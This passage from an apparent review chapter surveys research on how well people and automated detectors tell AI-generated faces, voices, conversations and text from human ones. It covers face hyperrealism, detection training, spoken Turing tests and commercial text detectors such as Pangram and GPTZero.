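People can be more likely to judge GAN-generated faces to be human than real ones. Miller and colleagues named this effect AI hyperrealism in 2023. They found it for White faces but not for faces of people of colour, according to the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*. Amy Dawel, the study's senior author, attributes the difference to training data in which White faces are overrepresented.

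The usual explanation starts from the idea that people perceive a face by how far it departs from an average one. GANs tend to reproduce the most common features of the faces they were trained on, so their portraits cluster near that average. Such faces are easy to process and feel familiar, and people take the familiarity as a sign that the face is real. People also expect AI to make mistakes, so they suspect a face that looks a bit odd, even though real faces are more likely than GAN faces to have unusual features.

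Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested how well people could detect portraits made by StyleGAN3, a GAN released in 2021. Without training, people with ordinary face recognition identified about 30% of the AI faces, and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%. The researchers also ran a forced-choice task with pairs of faces to rule out response bias, and report that untrained ordinary participants scored below chance on it.

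StyleGAN3 faces do not always produce such low scores. Untrained people did better than chance on them in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, who may have selected or presented the faces differently.

Hyperrealism also appears in older adults. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Each person saw 40 photographs of faces and 40 faces generated by StyleGAN2, a 2020 GAN, for three seconds each, and rated them from 0 (certainly fake) to 10 (certainly real). Both age groups rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, and the difference was larger among the older adults. "You’re actually worse than just guessing," said Natalie Ebner, who led the research, in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026).

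Participants rated the faces in a brain scanner, and 126 of them provided usable scans. The anterior insula, a region that helps people notice important or untrustworthy things, was less active when people looked at AI faces than at photographs, and less active the more real a face seemed to them. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a muted warning signal that contributes to the illusion. But the scans show only a correlation between insula activity and how real a face seemed. Lower activity could make a face seem trustworthy, or it could result from having already accepted the face as real. Insula activity also doesn't explain the effect of age, because it did not differ significantly between the younger and older adults.

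Hyperrealism may not extend to newer generators. StyleGAN2 was six years old when the brain-imaging paper appeared, and the researchers had removed faces with obvious flaws by hand. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and found no hyperrealism. Their 172 participants, all aged 18 to 30, told the AI faces from photographs at a rate above chance. The different generator could explain this result, but so could the choice of faces, which were evenly divided among Black, East Asian, South Asian and White people. Miller and colleagues had found hyperrealism only for White faces.

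As with the interrogators who picked GPT-4.5 over real people, scores below chance mean that viewers notice a real difference but misread it. They already see enough to do better if they learn that an average-looking, attractive face is a reason for suspicion, at least when it might have come from a GAN.

### Training people to use the cue correctly

Dawel and her colleagues at the Australian National University developed a training method based on this idea. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to pay attention to six qualities of a face:

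- symmetry
- proportionality
- attractiveness
- distinctiveness
- memorability
- expressiveness

*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes training that consisted of six blocks of 96 trials. In each trial, participants saw a face labelled as real or AI-made and rated it on one of these broad visual qualities. AI faces tend to score higher on the first three qualities and human faces on the others, but the researchers left participants to work this out for themselves.

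In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues tested participants before and after the training on faces they had not seen before. In one test, participants had to find the AI face among three, and their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Guessing would give 33%, so participants started slightly above chance. By the standard signal-detection model, the same skill in a choice between two faces would give about 56% before training and 88% afterwards.

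Every participant improved with training, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence also became a better guide to their accuracy. The researchers ruled out practice with the test as the cause of the gains by running a separate study in which people took the test twice. A laboratory in Canada obtained equally strong results with other participants, and the training worked just as well online.

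Training people to spot visible errors has had mixed results. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people given one of three kinds of instruction about AI faces scored around 60%, not significantly better than the 51% of an untrained group. Somoray and colleagues also found mixed results in research on training people to recognise deepfakes. Gray and colleagues did improve detection with about five minutes of training, in which they pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an oddly rendered hairline and then let participants practise with feedback. According to ScienceAlert, people with ordinary skills recognised 51% of AI faces after this training, compared with 31% for an untrained group, and super-recognisers recognised 64%, compared with 41% without training.

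Greater suspicion alone could produce such gains in the hit rate. Ivory and colleagues mention a training method that made people more sceptical but no better at classification. But the participants trained by Gray and colleagues also got better at choosing the AI face from a pair, so they had learned something about the faces. The training helped super-recognisers and others by similar amounts, which suggests that super-recognisers were already relying on something other than visible errors.

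The main problem with visible errors is that they disappear. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update, or just another prompt, can remove them. Counting fingers stops helping once generators draw hands correctly. A fraudster can also discard the flawed pictures, as the University of Florida researchers did when preparing their experiment.

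Dawel and her colleagues hope that general impressions will be more lasting clues. Any generator trained on huge numbers of faces may tend to produce typical ones, and a developer can't correct that as easily as a misshapen ear. But all the AI faces in their training came from StyleGAN3, which was five years old when the results appeared. The main question is whether newer generators make the same mistakes. StyleGAN3's faces aren't easy to recognise just because they are old, since people in the experiment by Guo and colleagues did worse on them than on faces from newer generators.

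Some evidence suggests that cues learned from one image generator don't always hold for another. When Ivory and colleagues asked how much each face would stand out in a crowd, people rated the photographs as less distinctive than the Firefly faces. This cue would therefore mislead people who had learned from StyleGAN3 that distinctive faces are human. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants remembered AI faces better than human ones, contrary to the lesson that AI faces are less memorable. They also found the AI faces more attractive, as the training would predict. So at least two of the six cues can reverse, while attractiveness may be more stable.

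Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that the clues may differ for other models and that they have no evidence of transfer yet. They also don't know how long the benefit lasts. To test transfer, they could train people on StyleGAN3 faces and then test them, without further feedback, on faces from Firefly and GPT-5. Participants might have learned only one generator's style, as the Czech readers may have with GPT-4o's.

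Training people with labelled examples could keep working even if the skill it teaches doesn't last. When a new generator appears, another hour or so of practice with labelled examples of its output might teach people its particular cues. That would help an identity checker who knows which generators fraudsters currently use. It would help much less on a dating site, where a portrait could come from any generator and the viewer wouldn't know which cues to look for.

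Untrained people often don't realise how poor their judgment is. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports on a test with 125 participants, including 36 super-recognisers, who had only a modest advantage. Dawel thinks people become overconfident because they know popular tools such as ChatGPT, whose faces are less realistic than those of the most advanced face generators. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found GPT-5's faces easier to recognise as AI-generated than those of the much older StyleGAN programs.

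### Voices and voice clones

The two main kinds of synthetic voice are generic text-to-speech voices and clones, which imitate a real person from a recording. In experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025), listeners recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. About 80% of the time, they thought a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person. A fraudster posing as someone's son mainly needs the voice to sound like him, because a worried parent may not be asking whether it is synthetic. But the parent also knows how the son speaks, which may help as much as such knowledge helped acquaintances see through imitated messages.

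Voice clones are harder to recognise as AI than generic AI voices. In research that Ivory and colleagues attribute to Lavan and colleagues, accuracy stayed below 60% even for generic voices, and listeners often could not distinguish clones from real people. People judge GAN faces to be more human than real ones, but Lavan and colleagues did not find this effect for voice clones, as they reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025).

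*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025) reports that listeners to mindfulness exercises were more likely to mistake AI voices for human ones when the voices were not labeled. The paper suggests that the setting may have contributed, because a calm synthetic voice suits a relaxation exercise. The same voice might sound less human in an argument or a joke.

Listeners in a Korean study (2026) did better, with 75.4% of answers correct. Scores may depend on how well a program handles a language. Ivory and colleagues cite research in which synthetic speech in languages other than English sounded less realistic because of its speech patterns. The listener's own language also made a small difference in the survey by Cooke and colleagues, where accuracy was 55.3% on audio in familiar languages and 52.3% in foreign ones.

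Ivory and colleagues tested whether people who are good at spotting AI faces are also good at spotting AI voices. Each of their 172 participants judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each AI-made. The AI voices were clones made with a tool from ElevenLabs, reading sentences from a standard passage. Participants could hear each voice only once, for less than three seconds on average.

Ivory and colleagues found that participants did better than chance with both faces and voices, but those who did well with faces were not reliably better with voices. This doesn't prove that the two abilities are separate. A score based on 40 quick judgments depends a lot on luck, which can hide a modest relationship, and the researchers say that their design could explain the result. Still, an employer can't assume that someone trained on portraits will also catch a fake phone call.

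Participants were more likely to be right about a face when they felt sure, but their confidence about voices did not track their accuracy. Someone's claim that they would have noticed a fake voice is therefore weak evidence that the voice was real.

### The spoken Turing test

Holding a conversation is harder for a machine than reading one sentence in a cloned voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen and reply aloud. They included voice versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

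The researchers recorded volunteers talking to the systems in a studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. They told some systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam grade, and some to sound as human as possible. They put the recordings online as a game, together with conversations between two people. Players listened to a conversation in English or Chinese and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments.

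To make the test harder, the researchers also used text-to-speech programs to voice entire scripted conversations. The table shows how often players judged the second speaker to be human.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 87% | 70% |
| Best speech-to-speech system | 31% (Kimi-K1.5) | 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Worst speech-to-speech system | 7% (Qwen3) | 10% (ChatGLM) |
| Best synthetic voice reading a script | 38% (Nari) | 37% (Spark) |

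No system came close to the human rate in either language, but the English figures are much less certain than the Chinese ones. Players recognised about 70% of human conversations overall, almost the same as the figure for Chinese alone, which is possible only if very few of the judgments were in English. Of roughly 900 judgments of human conversations, probably no more than about 50 were in English. Kimi-K1.5's English result of 31% may therefore be quite far from its true rate, but the gap in Chinese is too large and consistent to be luck.

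The researchers removed some clues that would have identified the systems. They discarded many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate, and evened out the pauses and volume. They also dropped recordings in which a system said it was an AI. A live caller would probably have recognized the systems more easily.

The researchers had annotators rate the conversations on 18 features to find out why the systems sounded artificial. The systems scored close to people on logic, memory and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. Their speech sounded emotionally flat, and they agreed with and praised the other speaker too much. For example, one system might call somebody's plan for a five-day trip to Korea absolutely amazing.

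Recording length made no significant difference to players' accuracy, whether the second speaker was a person, a speech-to-speech system or a scripted synthetic voice. But the longest recordings lasted only about a minute, so the test provides no evidence about a 15-minute phone call. Within a minute, more speech may add little because it repeats the same clues, such as flat intonation.

Players who were more familiar with AI did better. The most experienced group was right 78.8% of the time and the least experienced 64.2%, and Li, Gao and colleagues predict that passing will get harder as the public becomes more familiar with AI. But in the survey by Cooke and colleagues, knowledge of deepfakes made no difference. Talking to voice assistants teaches someone how a machine converses, whereas having heard of deepfakes does not.

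Newer speech systems may do better than these nine, which all date from 2024 or 2025. Their makers were selling helpful assistants, which don't need to hesitate or breathe audibly. A developer who wanted to pass the test could work on the features that the annotators marked down. Prompts did not help the speech systems as much as the persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 in typed conversation, perhaps because a prompt can change what a system says more easily than how it sounds.

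### Comparing the media

The studies used different tasks, but d′ again puts their results on a rough common scale. Where only overall accuracy is available, the d′ figure assumes an unbiased judge and equal numbers of AI and human items.

| Judges and material | Result | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues: survey of images, video and audio | 39% hits, 35% false positives | 0.09 |
| Dawel and colleagues: StyleGAN3 faces before training | 40% in a choice of three | 0.23 |
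| Guo and colleagues: StyleGAN2 faces | 57% on single faces | 0.35 |
| Microsoft quiz: images of many kinds | 62% on single images | 0.61 |
| Li, Gao and colleagues: Chinese conversations, GPT-4o | 77% hits, 30% false positives | 1.26 |
| Dawel and colleagues: StyleGAN3 faces after training | 80% in a choice of three | 1.65 |
| Guo and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces | 89% on single faces | 2.45 |

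Faces appear both near the top and at the bottom of the table, so the medium does not determine how hard the task is. In the only study here that tested every medium on the same people, the averages for images, silent video, audio and video with sound were within about five percentage points of each other. But in Guo and colleagues' experiment, changing the face generator changed accuracy by 32 points. Audio ranks slightly ahead of images in the pooled reviews, but the next voice program could change that.

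Conversation may be a partial exception, because a machine that talks has to get the words, voice and timing right at once. Combining several media can give viewers more chances to notice something wrong. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, participants correctly judged 49% of videos with synthetic picture and sound, but only 43.4% of those with a synthetic picture and authentic sound. Partly faked recordings may therefore be harder to detect than fully synthetic ones.

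## Human and machine judges given the same material

When people can't tell which of two texts came from an AI, either the texts contain no clue to their source or the readers are missing it. Researchers can test this by giving the same material to a different kind of judge. In the largest studies of this kind, programs distinguished human from AI material where people had mostly failed. In other studies, language models were also poor judges.

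### Short answers about short stories

Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment to separate failures of encoding from failures of readout. They used answers to eight short stories from a psychological test of how well someone understands other people's thoughts.

Zhao and colleagues kept only answers with full marks, so judges could not identify the AI answer by looking for a misunderstanding. They did not tell the models to sound human. They paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

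Sixteen people judged each pair. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's, and within each half the order of the two answers varied. In total, 3,824 people made one judgment each, so nobody could improve with practice or get tired. Under the same scheme, GPT-4 judged the GPT-4 pairs and GPT-5 the GPT-5 pairs.

| Judge | Source of AI answers | d′, finding the AI's answer | d′, finding the human's answer | Approximate share right |
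|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 77% and 72% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 65% and 28% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 65% and 56% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 91% and 90% |

The percentages in the last column are estimates from the d′ values. The textbook formula for a forced choice divides the difference between the two z values by √2, because comparing two items is easier than judging one. Zhao and colleagues skipped this division, so their d′ values are about 1.4 times as large as they would be under the formula used for the other studies' forced-choice values given earlier. After the division, people looking for the human's answer in the GPT-5 pairs had a d′ of 0.19, the same as the Czech readers who got no feedback.

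They also calculated d′ separately for each pair, from only eight judgments per question, and adjusted rates of 0 and 1. With so few judgments, a judge who was right every time would score only 2.56. GPT-5 came close to that maximum, which suggests it was right about 90% of the time.

People did better than chance in all four conditions, but they found the AI's answer more easily than the human's. In a forced choice, identifying one answer also identifies the other, so the wording of the question affected their score. It affected GPT-4's far more, because GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whichever source it was asked to find. The AI answers in its pairs were usually longer, so this helped it find the AI's answer but made it wrong most of the time when it had to find the human's.

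### The clues that people missed

To measure how much information the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues first looked at the clues that judges mentioned in their explanations. From these they defined 12 features:

- length
- amount of detail
- typos
- redundancy
- density of punctuation
- readability
- variety of vocabulary
- analytical tone
- conversational tone
- references to emotions
- references to social life
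- factual errors about the story

Software measured most of these, and the researchers marked redundancy and factual errors by hand. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the differences between two answers and predicts which one is human. It picked correctly in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. Given the cap on the area under the ROC curve, 92.5% accuracy in a forced choice implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.61 between the human answers and GPT-5's, apart from sampling error. People therefore scored poorly on the GPT-5 pairs mainly because they failed to use differences that were present in the text.

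GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, had fewer typos and were more repetitive, for instance restating the question. Length was almost no help in identifying GPT-5's answers, which stood out for their denser punctuation and lack of typos.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the judges' choices to see which clues each judge used. They compared each judge's weights with those of the best formula on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the judge weighted every feature just as the formula did. People scored 0.78 and 0.70 on the GPT-4 pairs in the two tasks, but 0.62 and 0.35 on the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5, as a judge, scored 0.92 in both tasks. On the GPT-5 pairs, people still took the longer answer to be the AI's, which had worked for GPT-4, and made little use of punctuation and typos.

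People's scores thus fell both because the difference between human and AI answers shrank and because the rule they relied on went out of date. The formula, which Zhao and colleagues refitted for the new model, scored six percentage points lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. People scored about 12 points lower at finding the AI's answer and 16 points lower at finding the human's.

Participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week had partly adapted. They did not rely on length when looking for GPT-5's answer, gave weight to punctuation and typos, and were more accurate than the others. Chatbot use had made no difference with the GPT-4 pairs. Their advantage with GPT-5 resembles that of the readers who write with chatbots, though participants reported their own chatbot use, and the frequent users may have differed from the others in other ways.

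The researchers fitted the formula to labelled answers about the same eight stories, an advantage the human judges lacked. Its success shows that the answers contained enough information to tell them apart, but not that a reader given a single pair and no examples could have found it. GPT-5, like the human judges, got no labelled examples, so its scores are the fairer comparison. But it was judging its own answers and may have recognised its own habits. Zhao and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, each on its own output, so their results can't distinguish a general skill at detecting AI text from self-recognition.

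GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. They usually named features that had influenced its choices but sometimes got the direction of that influence wrong. For example, GPT-5 listed analytical tone, readability and detail as signs of AI, but it tended to judge texts with those features to be human. The match between its explanations and its choices scored 0.30 on the same scale from −1 to 1, significantly lower than the match for people. A teacher who asks a chatbot why an essay looks AI-written may therefore get a correct verdict with incorrect reasons.

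### Rereading the transcripts of a live Turing test

Stuart Watt proposed in 1996 that a machine should take the interrogator's role, and pass if it judged as people do. *Inverse Turing Bench* applies a version of this idea to the three-party games that Jones and Bergen ran. Each of its 557 pairs of transcripts contains one conversation with a person and one with an AI, and the judge must pick the person. The machine judges could read the interrogator's questions but couldn't ask their own.

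The original interrogators were right in 54.6% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, in 89.4%. GPTZero gives each transcript a probability of being human, and the benchmark counted the transcript with the higher probability as its choice. When GPTZero labeled conversations one at a time, it was right 77.4% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the forced-choice design, since signal detection theory predicts that an unbiased judge who is right 77% of the time on single transcripts will be right about 86% of the time when choosing between two.

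The persona prompt accounts for most of the language models' errors:

| Judge | AI had a persona prompt (271 pairs) | AI had none (286 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 39.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.0% | 95.8% |

The prompt described an introverted 19-year-old and also told the AI to leave out apostrophes and final full stops and keep most replies under five words. Against this prompt, Opus 4.6 was only slightly better than chance at identifying the AI. Reversing the human interrogators' verdicts would have made them right 60.1% of the time, marginally better than Opus. The interrogators had detected about as much difference between the AI and the humans as Opus did, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

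GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it. It identified the rule-based ELIZA in only 59% of games, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. In the other games, GPTZero was right about 93% of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* concludes that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

Weaker language models were no better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 between 45% and 47%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40%. More time to reason made little difference to Opus 4.6 and seems to have hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 63% to 58%.

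These scores may overstate the machines' ability. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models they judged and may have seen the older models' output during training. All the personas came from a single prompt. The interrogators had also been trying to expose the AI, so their transcripts probably contain more evidence than an ordinary chat would.

### Six tasks in language and vision

A third comparison covers much more than conversation. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges then decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The judges saw answers singly, so the design was a yes/no task. People did slightly better than chance on average in every task:

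| Task | Right about human answers | Right about AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 46% |
| Associating a word with another | 58% | 47% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% |

The AI judges were mostly support vector machines, simple classifiers that learn a boundary between two categories. They worked from a numerical representation of each answer. On image descriptions, they correctly identified 72% of the human answers and 83% of the AI ones without seeing the images. On conversations, they correctly identified 65% of the human answers and 67% of the AI ones from a single sentence, while people had read the whole exchange.

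Much of this lead came from the classifiers' training. Zhang and colleagues retrained them on the same small number of labelled examples that some human judges had received as feedback. People then did better on image descriptions, the classifiers did better on word associations, and the two were about even on conversation. Classifiers that had never seen a particular generator's answers still beat people on descriptions and word associations, but did slightly worse on conversation. ChatGPT, given no examples, scored nearly ten points below people on descriptions.

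Human and machine judges also struggled with different generators. Among the conversation models, Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Meta, was the hardest for people to recognise and the easiest for the classifiers. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, people took it for a human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two humans. A ranking of generators by how human they seem can therefore reverse when classifiers replace people as judges.

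The generators in the language tasks included GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations behind the models of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between human and machine judges remains more useful, since both judged the same answers.

### Why some machine judges fail

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, people and language models chatted in anonymous groups of four for three minutes, and then everyone had to say which of the others were human. People were 72% accurate, and the AI judges were 47% accurate.

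Those AI judges were small open models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their results are therefore consistent with *Inverse Turing Bench*, in which small and older models also scored near or below 50%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was a worse judge than people and GPT-5 was a better one. How well AI judges perform seems to depend mainly on which model is used.

The AI participants were also easy for people to spot. Human messages averaged 5.3 words, and AI messages were more than three times as long. Each AI sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person, and people made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the AIs. Thirteen of the 17 human participants had a background in computing, which may also have helped them.

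The human judges' 72% accuracy is hard to interpret, because the paper says that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. Guessing would then be right one time in eight, and the AI judges' 47% would be well above chance, yet the paper describes them as poor judges. The other reported figures make more sense if accuracy counts each participant separately. People named 66% of the humans, and half of those they named were human. On that reading, about 28% of the participants they judged were human, so calling everybody an AI would also have been right 72% of the time. The human judges still had real skill, because they called only about 25% of the AIs human, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

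AI judges in the Turing Hotel called too many participants human, and a similar bias may explain a more extreme result. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots acting as judges identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. If most of those tests included an AI, the judges almost always answered "human", which may reflect response bias more than a poor ability to tell AI from humans. Zhao and colleagues' experiment and *Inverse Turing Bench* used forced choices, which ruled out that bias. A chatbot that does well in such a test could therefore still miss nearly every AI when it judges participants one at a time.

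### Imitating any agent, not only a human

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* defines a test for any two agents, A and B, in which B can be a machine and is both the judge and the agent being imitated. An instance of B talks to an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another instance of B or an instance of A instructed to imitate B. A passes if B identifies its partner correctly no more than 50% of the time, plus a small margin. Turing's game between a machine and a human is the special case in which B is a person.

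In one example from the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 questioned Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was imitating Claude. Claude accused it of performing "Claude-ness", and Gemini admitted that one of its earlier answers had been theatrical. Claude considered this the kind of honest reflection it would expect from a Claude model and concluded that Gemini was one.

A may fail against C even if A passes against B and B passes against C. Although B can imitate C, A has only shown that it can satisfy B's questions, and C may ask different ones. The paper proves that A does pass against C under extra conditions. Roughly, B must sometimes test its partner's ability to imitate C, and B must be able to question and judge much as C would.

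The test can also fail an agent A that is able to imitate B but knows nothing about B. Suppose every instance of B knows a secret password and asks its partner for it. A fails immediately, even if it could imitate everything else about B. In a variant of the test, A can interview a copy of B beforehand, learn the password and then pass. In a further variant, a third agent is the judge. Experiments in which programs try to tell people from AI models are of this type, with a human as the agent to imitate.

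The paper also defines a much stricter standard, under which A's output must be almost identical in distribution to B's in every possible context. An agent that met this standard would pass with any judge, because the total variation distance between two distributions limits how accurately any judge can tell them apart. But nobody can check every context, so in practice the result depends on how well the judge chooses which ones to try.

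When the researchers ran the test on nine language models, the scores ranked them much as standard benchmarks do. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found hardly any relationship between how well an AI model passed as human and how well it did on standard measures. For example, the image-captioning model GIT had a better captioning score than BLIP, but people more often took BLIP's captions for human. The judges' methods may explain the difference. The language models acting as judges asked more questions about science, mathematics and logic than people do in Turing tests, and a weaker model will fail such questions however well it copies human style.

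A pass in the generalised test still depends on the judge's skill. If B can't tell its own kind from others, every model passes against it. The definition also sets only an upper limit on B's accuracy, so A passes even if B notices a difference and consistently misreads it, as the interrogators of GPT-4.5 did. The overall scores, like chess ratings, measure a model's performance relative to a particular group of models, so adding stronger judges could change them.

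### What a pass with human judges establishes

GPT-4.5 and Llama passed with their persona prompts because interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the human. GPTZero later picked out the human from the transcripts in about 93% of the games against language models, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.63 between the human and AI conversations, apart from sampling error. The pass is still a true finding about those interrogators, but it doesn't show that the models talked like people in every respect.

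Successful detection therefore supports a more durable conclusion than failed detection. Once a judge has reliably separated a set of human texts from a set of AI texts, we know that the two sources differed, even if other judges later fail to separate them. However many judges fail, another might still succeed, so a claim that a model is indistinguishable from people is always provisional. It becomes more credible when very different kinds of judges fail on the same material, including trained detectors, strong language models and people who work with AI text every day.

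A judge that succeeds with one generator may fail with another. People's rule about length stopped working within one generation of GPT models, and GPTZero, which had recognised persona-prompted language models, performed nearly at chance on a chatbot from the 1960s. A pass judged by humans is still useful as a warning, because people who meet a convincing AI online usually aren't using a detector.

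## Automated detectors tested on known texts, images and recordings

In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector for AI writing. It caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and the company withdrew it six months later. In late 2026, researchers tested a commercial detector called Pangram 4.1 on tens of thousands of texts. It caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. Those figures apply to texts of several hundred words with a single author, human or AI. Detectors do worse on shorter texts and on texts that a person and an AI produced together.

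Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, some learn from labelled examples, and some are general-purpose language models that a user asks whether a text is AI-generated. Watermark detectors look for a signal that the generator was designed to add.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. A detector can run a finished text through a language model and record the probability the model gives each successive word. People choose improbable words more often than another model does, so a very predictable text is more likely to be AI-made.

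The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]<sup>1/n</sup>

If the model gives four successive words probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing between about three equally likely words each time. If the words are less expected, with probabilities of 50%, 1%, 25% and 2%, the perplexity is 14. The detector classifies every text with a perplexity below a set cutoff as AI-generated. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes this method as its simplest baseline, in the equivalent form of an average log-probability.

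Predictability also depends on the subject. If a user asks a chatbot for a story about a tax inspector on Neptune, a detector without access to the request will rate some of the words improbable. A method called Binoculars corrects for this with two related models, an observer and a performer. It uses the observer to measure how improbable the text is, then divides that by how improbable the performer's own predictions are at the same points, also measured with the observer. An odd subject raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Binoculars' developers claimed to catch over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but they also warned against using any detector without human supervision.

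These methods need no examples of AI writing, but they can mistake predictable human writing for AI output. Liang and colleagues showed this in the 2023 study that Garland cites, which is now a chapter of the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The seven detectors they tested flagged most of the essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

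Liang and colleagues then changed the essays' vocabulary to test whether word choice caused the false flags. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs. A non-native student could therefore lower the risk of a false accusation by having a chatbot rewrite an essay the student wrote without AI.

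### Training a classifier on labelled examples

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from many texts labelled "human" or "AI". It adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, without being told what to look for, so it can pick up on many habits of AI writing besides predictability.

OpenAI's withdrawn program was a classifier of this type. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) states that nobody can reliably detect all AI text, and a later note attributes the withdrawal to the program's low accuracy. Its hit rate and false-positive rate give a d′ of about 0.7, slightly below that of the average player of the hotel-review quiz. If one essay in ten were AI-made, only about a quarter of the essays it flagged would have been AI-made.

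A classifier makes its most harmful mistakes on human texts that resemble AI writing, and a random collection of human texts contains few of these. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, searches for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags after a first round of training. If the classifier flags a person's enthusiastic hotel review, for example, they have a language model write a closely matching review, called a "synthetic mirror", and add both to the training data with the correct labels. The two reviews have almost everything in common except their source, so the classifier has to learn how human and AI writing differ.

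Other researchers have confirmed that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, chosen so that any flag would almost certainly be an error. Pangram flagged two, while an open detector flagged 1,593 (8%). In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero made an error on 200 older human texts or on new texts from three recent models. However, 200 human texts are too few to show that false positives are extremely rare, since a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

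Epoch AI, a research group, compared three commercial detectors in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Epoch AI also had three leading models write 297 passages from short, plain requests. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

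Commercial detectors do not always fit a single method. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies within a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* describes it as a trained neural classifier. Both descriptions could be right if the classifier uses perplexity as an input.

The company's *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.9916. But any detector with those two error rates would have an area of at least 0.996, so the three figures probably come from different sets of texts. The larger test of Pangram 4.1 found a miss rate of about 3%, roughly ten times the company's figure for Pangram 4.

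### Asking a general language model

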